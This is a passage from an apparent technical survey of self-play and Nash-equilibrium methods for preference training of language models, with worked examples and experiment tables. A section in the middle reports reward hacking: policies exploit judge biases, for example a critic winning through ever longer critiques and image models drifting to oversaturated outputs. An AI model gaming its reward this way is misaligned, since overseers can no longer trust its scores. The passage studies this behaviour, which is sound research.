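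The total of 0.7 is three times 0.233, the cyclic part that the earlier test found for each pair. If the cyclic part of the preference probabilities is zero, the rotation disappears and GRPO raises the policy's average score. A nonzero cyclic part doesn't necessarily make the policy circle forever. For example, Bradley–Terry preferences usually have a cyclic part when measured in probabilities, but small steps still lead to the top response.

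#### What happens to a diversity bonus

A developer might add a diversity bonus to keep the policy from settling on one response. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO weakens such a bonus. A pairwise bonus keeps none of the weight it has in the true gradient with two responses per prompt, a third with four, and three sevenths with eight. In one experiment, they trained a model with two responses per prompt and rewarded it for both quality and diversity, but its number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65.

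The corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. With Team-GRPO, the number was 4.56. But it can't be used to train on group win rates, because the average is 0.5 with or without any given response, so every response would get zero credit. The training experiments covered diversity and matching survey answers, so they don't show how much a language model circles when it trains on win rates.

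### Mixed evidence on reward hacking

Researchers often use group comparisons to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images. When a reward model scored each image separately, the scores within a group were often nearly equal. GRPO divides by the spread of these scores, so tiny differences produced large updates. One reward model led to oversaturated images and another to unnaturally dark ones.

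Using each image's win rate within the group avoided these artifacts. On the paper's benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the model trained on win rates scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best model trained on separate scores and 61.3 before training. It also came first on three measures of image quality that none of the training runs had used as rewards.

Gao and colleagues call this reward harmless when used alone, presumably because the factor K/(K − 1) then changes only the step size. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because the judge that compared images was a different model from the models that scored them.

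Some of the wider spread of win rates is noise. If eight images are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, their win rates have a typical standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation makes updates from the randomly judged group about as large as those from the consistently ranked group.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, tested group comparisons on long research reports. The policy wrote eight reports per prompt, and a judge picked winners over several elimination rounds. The table gives scores on a separate research benchmark:

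| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Win rate over all pairs in the group | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament setting at that point | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The falling score in the first row is consistent with reward hacking, and the group win rate did much better. The tournament's advantage over the plain win rate is less certain, because only 6 of the 10 tournament settings were ahead at the end and neighboring settings sometimes differed by six points or more. The same judge model produced the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so some of the gains could come from exploiting that judge.

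Competition doesn't always stop a model from exploiting the judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model learned both to solve math problems and to criticize its own solutions. A weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct, and the critic's reward was the negative of the solver's. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored long answers.

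With critiques limited to 150 words, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training the solver alone, and its accuracy then held up while the solver-only accuracy declined. But debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions, so part of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. The critic has more ways to exploit the judge because it can tailor its argument to the solution, whereas each response in a GRPO group is generated without access to the others.

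These studies suggest that comparisons are often a better reward than separate scores, but they provide little evidence about cycling, because a policy can exploit a judge even if the judge's preferences contain no cycles.

### How to spot cycling

The training reward won't reveal a cycle. With group win rates it is flat by construction, and Yang and colleagues warn that their tournament reward is no guide to convergence because the set of competitors keeps changing. These checks use saved checkpoints instead:

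- Compare each new checkpoint with several older ones, not just the last. In the run with η = 10, every update wins or ties against the one before, but the policy after 13 updates wins only 35% of its comparisons with the policy after 4. If the new checkpoint also loses to the ones in between, training has probably just made the model worse. A cycle requires the new checkpoint to beat an intermediate one that beats the old one. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so all three results need to be clearly on the right side of 50%.
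- Track the win rate against a fixed opponent that takes no part in training. Repeated rises and falls suggest cycling, while a steady decline more likely means that the policy is exploiting the judge or forgetting something.
- Look for old habits that come back. Answers might become shorter, then more formal, then long again. If the latest responses resemble those from 500 steps ago more than those from 200 steps ago, the policy may be on a second lap.
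- Examine prompts one at a time. Policies can circle at different speeds on different prompts, so the average over all prompts may look steady even when many of them are changing. Sampling 20 responses from each checkpoint on a few dozen prompts is enough to see whether the most common kind of answer keeps changing.
- Repeat part of the run with half the learning rate. Near the equilibrium, this should roughly double the length of a lap. Random swings in the judge's verdicts have no reason to slow down by the same factor.
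- Test a mixture of checkpoints by choosing one at random for each response. In the running example, the worst win rate of always giving A is 40%, of B 30% and of C 10%, but an even mixture never falls below 43.3%. A mixture that is harder to beat than any of its members is good evidence that the checkpoints have different weaknesses, as they would in a cycle.

If the policy has stopped changing, these checks may find nothing, because the policy may no longer produce the response that would beat it. Sampling from earlier checkpoints or other models can recover such a response. If one of those checkpoints or models reliably beats the final policy but lost to a checkpoint in between, the policy has probably stopped partway around a cycle.

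## Algorithms that make self-play converge

Plain self-play goes in cycles because each update improves the policy against an opponent that the same update then replaces. The two main ways to stop this are to pull every update back toward a fixed policy, which damps the cycles, and to measure win rates against the policy that training is about to produce instead of the current one.

### Adding a fixed anchor: Nash-MD and INPO

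Plain self-play uses the latest policy as both the opponent and the KL anchor. Nash-MD and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) add a second anchor, π_ref, which never changes. Both use the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\; \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \text{ beats } \mu_t)\big)$$

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to 1. The step size is η, the strength of the fixed penalty is τ, and the opponent is μ_t. Each update moves the policy a fraction ητ of the way back to the anchor, measured in log-probabilities, and then favors responses with high win rates. With τ = 0 and the latest policy as the opponent, this is the multiplicative update from the previous section.

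The two methods differ only in the opponent. In Nash-MD, introduced by Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the anchor, proportional to π_t^(1−ητ) π_ref^(ητ). This mixture multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, so a response must be reasonably likely under both policies to appear often. If the policy gives a response with probability 0.0001 and the anchor gives it with probability 0.25, an equal geometric mixture gives it a weight of 0.005 before rescaling, compared with about 0.125 in an ordinary mixture.

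INPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, uses the current policy itself. This is easier in practice, because exact sampling from a geometric mixture of two language models is intractable and Nash-MD has to approximate it. INPO also avoids estimating win rates. It draws two responses from the current policy, gets one verdict from the judge, and trains the new policy π so that

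$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{winner})}{\pi(\text{loser})} - \eta\tau \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{winner})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{loser})} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(\text{winner})}{\pi_t(\text{loser})}$$

is close to η/2. A single verdict is noisy, but Zhang and colleagues proved that minimizing the average squared error over enough pairs gives exactly the update above.

The next table compares INPO with plain self-play on the running example. Both start from an even mix and use η = 2, and INPO also uses a uniform anchor with τ = 0.1. The best response to the equilibrium would win exactly 50% of the time.

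| Updates | Plain self-play: A, B, C | Win rate of best response | INPO: A, B, C | Win rate of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56.7% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 55%, 35%, 10% | 56.0% | 48%, 36%, 16% | 55.5% |
| 10 | 81%, 12%, 7% | 53.1% | 55%, 28%, 17% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 75%, 1%, 24% | 57.0% | 52%, 28%, 20% | 53.6% |

Plain self-play shifts toward A and then toward C, and almost stops producing B along the way. INPO converges, but to a policy that A still beats 53.6% of the time, so more updates wouldn't help.

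### The KL penalty changes the equilibrium

INPO and Nash-MD solve a modified game, in which a policy's score against an opponent is

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. In the running example with a uniform anchor and τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium gives A, B and C 52%, 28% and 20% of the time, compared with 57%, 14% and 29% in the original equilibrium. If the anchor instead gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the regularized equilibrium gives A 16% of the time and B and C 42% each. B then wins 64% of its comparisons with this equilibrium policy.

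The original equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Rearranging the modified score shows how much of this guarantee is left. If π*_τ is the regularized equilibrium, then for any opponent π,

$$P(\pi^{*}_{\tau} \text{ beats } \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}_{\tau}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

So the policy still wins at least half the time against any opponent that is at least as close to the anchor. It can lose to opponents further away, and an opponent that always gives one response y can win up to 1/2 + τ log(1/π_ref(y)) of the time. With three equally likely responses and τ = 0.1, the margin above one half is at most 11 percentage points. For a long answer with log(1/π_ref(y)) = 200, setting τ = 0.01 allows a margin of 2, so the bound is useless because win rates can't exceed 1. Limiting the margin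 to one percentage point would require τ = 0.00005.

A developer may still prefer the regularized equilibrium. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model may be most accurate on responses like the anchor's. Beating every opponent is of little use if the preference model is unreliable, and the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the model is more likely to be accurate.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of the developer's choice to the SPPO loss, so the penalty doesn't have to be the usual KL divergence. If the penalty meets certain conditions, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty.

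### Looking one step ahead: EGPO

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* makes two updates from the same starting point. The first produces a provisional policy, and the second uses that provisional policy as the opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t)\big)$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \text{ beats } \pi_{t+1/2})\big)$$

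The running example with τ = 0 and η = 5 shows what the second step does by itself. The policy starts as an even mix of A, B and C. B has the highest win rate against that mix, so the provisional policy favors B, with 37% A, 44% B and 19% C. Plain self-play would end its update there. But A does best against the provisional policy, so the second step gives 48% A, 35% B and 17% C, which is closer to the equilibrium.

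Close to the equilibrium, each plain update with this step size moves the policy about 13% further away, while each two-step update moves it about 11% closer. If the step size is too large, such as η = 10, the two-step update also moves the policy away.

The second step doubles the number of comparisons. Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids this by predicting each response's next win rate. It adds the latest change in the win rate to the current one and updates as if the prediction were correct. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that this method reaches the original equilibrium without any KL penalty. After an initial phase, the policy's shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per update. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability.

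### Moving the anchor: COMAL and Nash Prox

The Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm, described by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) in *COMAL*, recovers the original equilibrium by solving a series of regularized games:

1. Use the starting model as the KL anchor.
2. Train with INPO or a similar method until the policy reaches the regularized equilibrium.
3. Make that policy the new anchor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

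Each round solves a game whose equilibrium differs from the original game's, but its solution is at least as close to the original equilibrium as the previous anchor was. Once the policy reaches the original equilibrium and the anchor moves there, the penalty no longer pulls the policy away. Liu and colleagues proved that the policy converges for any fixed penalty strength, so developers don't have to weaken the penalty over time.

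A complete round amounts to

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \text{ beats } \pi_{k+1})/\tau\big)$$

This is the plain self-play update with η = 1/τ, except that the opponent is the new policy instead of the old one. The new policy appears on both sides, which is why each round needs its own training loop. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform starting anchor, the running example gives:

| Rounds of COMAL | A | B | C | Win rate of best response |
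|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 63% | 18% | 19% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 62% | 11% | 28% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 56% | 15% | 29% | 50.2% |
| Original equilibrium | 57% | 14% | 29% | 50.0% |

The first round ends where INPO did, and later rounds spiral in toward the original equilibrium. The proof covers only the KL distance to the equilibrium, so the best response's win rate can rise slightly from one round to another, as it does here between rounds 2 and 4. Close to the equilibrium, each round divides the distance by about 1.46, the same factor by which one plain self-play update with η = 10 multiplies it.

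Liu and colleagues ran several methods on a different three-response cycle. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all cycled, INPO converged to the wrong point, and COMAL reached the equilibrium.

Nash Prox, from Tiapkin and colleagues, also uses a moving anchor but keeps the fixed one. The opponent is always the current policy. One KL penalty ties the policy to the starting model, and another ties it to a target policy that slowly follows it. In the version used for training, the target's weights are a moving average of the policy's weights. The second penalty stabilizes each update, and because the target catches up with the policy, Nash Prox still converges to the regularized equilibrium. It suits a developer who wants stable training and a policy that stays near the starting model, a constraint that COMAL removes.

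### What the convergence proofs assume

All the results in this table are for the latest policy, so none requires averaging checkpoints. "Distance" means the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy, and T is the number of updates.

| Method | Opponent at each update | Destination | Proved speed with exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Geometric mixture of policy and anchor | Regularized equilibrium | Distance at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), with shrinking steps |
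| INPO | Current policy | Regularized equilibrium | Distance shrinks like 1/T with shrinking steps, or by a constant factor per update with small fixed steps |
| EGPO | Current policy, then provisional policy | Regularized equilibrium | Distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update |
| Nash Prox | Current policy | Regularized equilibrium | Distance shrinks by a constant factor per round, if each round solves its game accurately |
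| COMAL | Current policy, with an anchor that moves each round | Original equilibrium | Converges, but with no stated rate |

With a small enough τ, EGPO can also get within ε of the original equilibrium in a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε for a given step size.

These speeds don't predict training time well. With τ = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. The step sizes that proofs allow can also be far smaller than necessary. Liu and colleagues' proof for INPO with fixed steps allows η up to 0.196 at τ = 0.1, yet η = 2 worked in the running example. EGPO's proof limits the step size to 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. This limit is 0.14 for three responses and practically zero for a language model.

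COMAL's proof assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the starting model can give. The proof therefore doesn't cover prompts with a Condorcet winner, because the equilibrium policy for those prompts always gives the winner. Plain self-play with small steps finds the winner in that case, so this gap in the proof matters less than it seems.

The training runs also departed from the theory. INPO's loss matches its update only if both responses are random samples from the current policy, but Zhang and colleagues trained on the best and worst of eight responses. EGPO's theory requires pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Since most of those would be gibberish, the experiment used varied samples from the current policy instead.

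Most of the proofs also treat the probability of each response as a separate number that training can set freely, but Tiapkin and colleagues' results cover policies with shared parameters if the gradients meet certain conditions and the batches grow during training. In the general case with many prompts, halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

Noisy verdicts slow convergence too. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) considers players who see only the noisy results of their own moves. After t rounds, the average policy's error can then shrink like t^(−1/2), but the latest policy's expected error can shrink no faster than t^(−1/3). If players also see their opponent's moves, the latest policy can reach the t^(−1/2) rate. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026)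 builds on this with an algorithm that controls the noise in the estimates. Developers normally see both responses in a comparison, so the faster rate is the relevant one, though neither result is about neural networks.

Small steps are not always necessary. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that if a measure of the preferences' structure is below 1, training can drop the penalty for moving away from the latest policy, jump to the KL-penalized best response at every step, and still converge. The running example behaves similarly. With a uniform anchor, these jumps converge at τ = 0.2 but keep cycling at τ = 0.1.

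### Results against many opponents

A method that aims for an equilibrium should hold up against every opponent, so the most relevant experiments compare each trained policy with many others. Munos and colleagues trained summarization models on Reddit posts and had PaLM 2 Large compare 14 policies with one another. This table shows four of them. The mixture in Nash-MD gives the anchor a weight of 12.5%.

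| Policy | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Plain self-play with a KL penalty | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 99.0% | 50.0% | 40.2% |
| Nash-MD | 98.2% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

This version of Nash-MD beat all 13 of the other policies. If the starting model had been the only opponent, RLHF would have come first and Nash-MD no better than sixth. The policy trained specifically to beat the starting model did so less often than the other three, probably because such a weak opponent soon stopped providing a useful signal. Munos and colleagues used the same untuned settings for all the game-based methods, and they caution against treating the results as a fair comparison with RLHF.

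COMAL's experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and up to 42 training iterations. An 8-billion-parameter preference model judged both the training comparisons and the final test on AlpacaEval's prompts. Liu and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each method, including two versions of INPO, one with strong KL penalties and one with weak ones.

| Method | Win rate against starting model | Against INPO, strong penalties | Against INPO, weak penalties | Average over seven checkpoints |
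|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| INPO, strong penalties | 77.0% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| INPO, weak penalties | 73.7% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 59.2% |
| COMAL | 74.5% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 60.9% |

COMAL beat all six other checkpoints, but its 51.3% win rate against INPO with weak penalties is within the noise for 805 prompts. The two runs were identical for the first 12 iterations. After that, COMAL moved its anchor and took smaller steps for stability, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Some of the gain could also come from exploiting the judge. If the checkpoints had been ranked only by win rate against the starting model, INPO with strong penalties would have come first.

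EGPO's experiment fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on safety prompts and again used one preference model for training and testing. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat those of every other method. They won 56% to 58% of comparisons with online IPO, 53% to 56% with Nash-MD, and only 51% to 53% with magnetic preference optimization, another regularized method. Implementation mattered more than any of these differences between methods. One version of Nash-MD beat the starting model 73% of the time, while another, from a public code library, beat it 55% of the time.

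Tiapkin and colleagues tested with a separate, larger judge, which makes their result more convincing on this point. With Gemma 3 4B, Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO, both with a 1.7-point margin of error. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available code would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. For Nash-MD, the main obstacle was sampling from geometric mixtures.

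### Results against one baseline

Larger gains come from tests with a single opponent. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, against GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4-0314:

| Method and source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO, reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
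| INPO, reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO, preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO, preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO, preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO clearly improved the model's scores, and better use of each comparison seems a more likely explanation than convergence to an equilibrium after only three rounds. Handling cycles can't explain most of the gain, because a reward model's preferences contain no cycles, yet INPO led iterative DPO by about 10 points with the reward model, compared with 8 to 14 points with the preference model. The fixed anchor wasn't the main cause either, since INPO with the preference model still scored 41.6% and 36.5% without it. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted INPO's approach to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment* and also report gains over earlier methods.

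Tang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same small judge as the original SPPO work, support a fixed anchor more strongly. When they ran SPPO on Mistral 7B for nine rounds, its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate peaked in the third. Adding a penalty for drifting from the anchor raised the third-round win rate from 28.5% to 35.4%. The gain was 4.9 points for a Llama 8B model and 1.3 points for Gemma 2B. Tang and colleagues attribute SPPO's decline to the policy exploiting the judge's errors. They didn't test whether the anchor prevented cycling, so it may have helped by keeping the policy near responses that the judge could assess.

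### When training never finds the winning response

All the proofs in the table assume that training can learn the win rate of every response, but in practice it learns only about the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that INPO can fail for this reason. The paper constructs a case in which the number of comparisons needed grows like e^(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.01, INPO could use nine billion pairs and still have at least an even chance of making no real progress toward the equilibrium.

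The KL formula helps explain how such a large number could arise. A lead of 0.25 in win rate multiplies a response's odds by e^(0.25/τ), which is about 72 billion at τ = 0.01. A response that the starting model almost never gives can therefore be common at equilibrium, but its wins can't be observed until training happens to sample it. The result is a worst case, and good answers may rarely be so improbable in practice, but when they are, neither a KL penalty nor a look-ahead step would help find them.

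Nan and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to find useful comparisons, using responses on which the current policy and some alternative could still disagree, given the data so far. An extra loss term keeps the main policy close to its previous version. ENPO avoids the exponential growth in theory, but the number of comparisons per round grows with the cube of the round number, reaching about a million in round 100.

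For language models, DENPO replaces the search with an approximation that takes less compute. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for three rounds, three times per setting. At the default step size, DENPO scored 50.7% on Arena-Hard and INPO scored 50.8%. With steps eight times as large and a weaker KL penalty, DENPO rose to 55.1% and INPO fell to 17.7%, below the 36.4% the model scored before training.

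This shows that DENPO tolerates large steps much better than INPO. It is weaker evidence that DENPO beats a well-tuned INPO, because INPO did best at the smallest step size tested and might have improved with smaller ones. The benchmark scores also don't show whether DENPO found rare winning responses or was just more stable. A direct test would plant a strong response that the starting model almost never gives, then check whether each method finds it.

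## Training against a mixture of opponents

In self-play, the policy learns to beat its latest version and can forget how to beat earlier ones. Training against a mixture keeps earlier versions, or other models, as opponents. For each prompt, the training program draws one opponent from a pool, with a set probability for each. The expected reward is then the policy's average win rate over the pool, weighted by those probabilities, similar to the average over WildBench's three baselines. Writing-RL's schedule instead uses one reference at a time for each prompt.

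Training against a mixture still targets a best response, but to the average opponent, so the mixture's weights determine which response has the highest win rate. Even against a mixed opponent, the policy can learn to always give the same response. In the running example, every response wins half the time against the equilibrium mixture of A, B and C, so a policy trained against that mixture could end up always giving B, which loses to A 70% of the time. The first two methods below therefore treat the whole weighted store as their result, not just the last policy trained.

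### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, chooses the best response to the average of all past choices. Starting from A, the running example goes as follows:

| Choices so far | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | C |
| A, C | 45.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | B |
| A, C, B | 53.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% | B |
| A, C, B, B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 32.5% | A |
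| A, C, B, B, A | 56.0% | 50.0% | 38.0% | A |

Repeated best responses to the latest choice would have moved from B to A at the fourth step. Fictitious play repeats B because the average still contains enough C for B to beat. If a tie repeats the previous choice, the average then develops like this:

| Number of choices | A | B | C | Win rate of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 55.0% |
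| 100 | 52% | 21% | 27% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 15% | 26% | 50.4% |
| Equilibrium | 57% | 14% | 29% | 50.0% |

The individual choices keep cycling from A to C to B in longer and longer runs. The first long run of A lasts 11 steps, and the next two last 35 and 53. Only the average converges, so if a developer kept the latest policy, some response would still beat it easily.

Fictitious play can also find a Condorcet winner that exact best responses miss, such as the response in the earlier example that narrowly beats three others in a cycle. As the average of past choices becomes more balanced, the responses in the cycle beat that average by less. After about 40 steps, the Condorcet winner becomes and remains the best response.

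For a language model, each of those steps would be a training run, so a thousand steps is out of the question.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which can choose the weights more cleverly. "Oracle" here means the training procedure that finds a best response. The method repeats four steps:

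1. Measure the win rate of every stored policy against every other.
2. Use this table to compute a weight for each stored policy.
3. Train a new policy to beat the weighted mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the store.

Several older methods are special cases that differ only in the weights:

| Weights | Method |
|---|---|
| All on the policy now in training | Self-play |
| All on the last finished policy | Repeated best responses |
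| Equal for all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the win-rate table | Double oracle |

With equilibrium weights, the running example needs only three policies. The store starts with A, and the best response to A is C. Since C beats A, the equilibrium of the two puts all its weight on C, and the best response to C is B. The store now contains all three responses, and its equilibrium weights are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. No response beats that mixture, so the process stops. The example has only three responses to find, but Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the method has to go through every possible strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

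With a language model, step 3 gives only an approximate best response, so a response that beats the mixture may exist even if training doesn't find one.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents depend on familiar opponents. They trained pairs of agents at laser tag, a maze game in which players score by tagging each other, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Then they paired agents from different runs. The table shows how much lower the two players' combined score was with an unfamiliar partner:

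| Map | Trained only with each other | Trained against mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

The second column comes from a faster, parallel approximation of PSRO with ten levels of policies. On the last map, five levels did almost as well as ten, losing 15.6%, while three levels lost 24.6%. When the researchers used only the top-level policy instead of the mixture, the losses on the three maps were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. A single policy trained against a mixture kept much of the benefit, which matters to developers who want to release one model. Two other games, where the players had little need to react to each other, didn't have this problem. As with the Go exploits, these losses probably overstate the problem for language models, whose responses to a prompt don't react to each other.

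### The AlphaStar league

The best-known use of stored opponents is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a league of agents that regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as opponents. The league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, which became the final program. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on all past players in the league, with more weight on those they found hardest to beat, and 15% mainly on old opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
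- Main exploiters, which played only the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters, which played all past players and looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players. Once an exploiter had found a weakness, a frozen copy of it stayed in the store, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. The researchers periodically reset exploiters to their starting point, a model trained on human games, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

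The final program ranked above 99.8% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a smaller setup with one map and one match-up. The first test compared ways of choosing opponents when the league had only main agents:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted toward the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
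| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

With self-play, the agent learned quickly but forgot some of what it had learned. Training only against stored opponents prevented this but left the agent 246 to 376 Elo points weaker. Combining the two gave the best result on both measures, although its 21-point Elo lead predicts a win rate of only 53% against the self-play agent.

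Specialist opponents raised the rating more. Adding main exploiters raised it from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 84% against the version without exploiters. But nine of the full league's twelve agents were exploiters, and each agent used 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, so three quarters of the chips trained agents not intended for release. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes the large increase in computation. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gives exploiters specific goals to make them better at finding weaknesses.

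### Past checkpoints in language model training

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO) describes a game among several policies, in which each update favors responses with a high average win rate over all the other players. In most of the experiments, the other players are recent checkpoints of the policy itself. In each round the current policy writes pairs of responses, a reward model picks the winner of each pair, and the loss compares the new policy's probabilities with a weighted combination of the checkpoints' probabilities.

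The checkpoints act more like KL anchors than opponents in this version. If the weights λ_j sum to 1, minimizing the squared loss exactly gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_{j} \pi_{t-j}(y)^{\lambda_j}\Big)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, w_t(y)\big)$$

where w_t(y) is the win rate against the current policy and η is the step size. Past checkpoints appear in the product, which is the anchor, but not in the win rate. The paper treats this loss as equivalent to the theoretical update, but pairs written by the current policy can only measure win rates against the current policy. To make the checkpoints true opponents, a developer would have to sample responses from them too.

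An anchor made from past checkpoints can still steady training. With η = 1 and equal weights on the current and previous policies, the policy still cycles near the running example's equilibrium, but each lap takes about 88 updates, up from 59 in plain self-play, and leaves the policy about 8% further from the equilibrium instead of 40%.

The experiments trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds, then used GPT-5-mini as the judge:

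| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO with past checkpoints | 57.3% | 52.3% |

MNPO also led INPO on AlpacaEval under two other judges, and its lead ranged from 1.0 to 4.8 points across all three judges. The final judges differed from the reward model used in training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting that reward model. As with INPO's gains under a reward model, the gains can't come from handling preference cycles. Tuning may explain some of the lead, because the researchers searched over six values for each checkpoint weight but ran INPO with its published settings.

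Another test varied the number of players, counting the policy being trained as one. The AlpacaEval score rose from 53.3% with one player to 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. The paper classifies INPO as a three-player method because it uses both the latest policy and the starting model. INPO's fixed anchor may therefore provide much of the gain from a third player, without the need to store more checkpoints.

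A second version of MNPO trains three policies together, each with its own reward model. This version has no convergence guarantee. The policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval, about 2 to 4 points more than when the researchers trained two at a time. Adding a player also adds a reward model, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### Outside models as opponents

*Elo-Evolve* uses other models as true opponents. Its main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B against Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B, choosing opponents with ratings close to the policy's own. An opponent's weight is proportional to

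$$\exp\!\big(-|R_{\text{policy}} - R_{\text{opponent}}|/T\big)$$

where R is an Elo rating and T controls how sharply the weights favor close opponents. The researchers set the starting ratings at 1,350 for the policy and 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000 for the opponents, which gives these initial weights:

| T | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
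| 200 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 33% | 28% |

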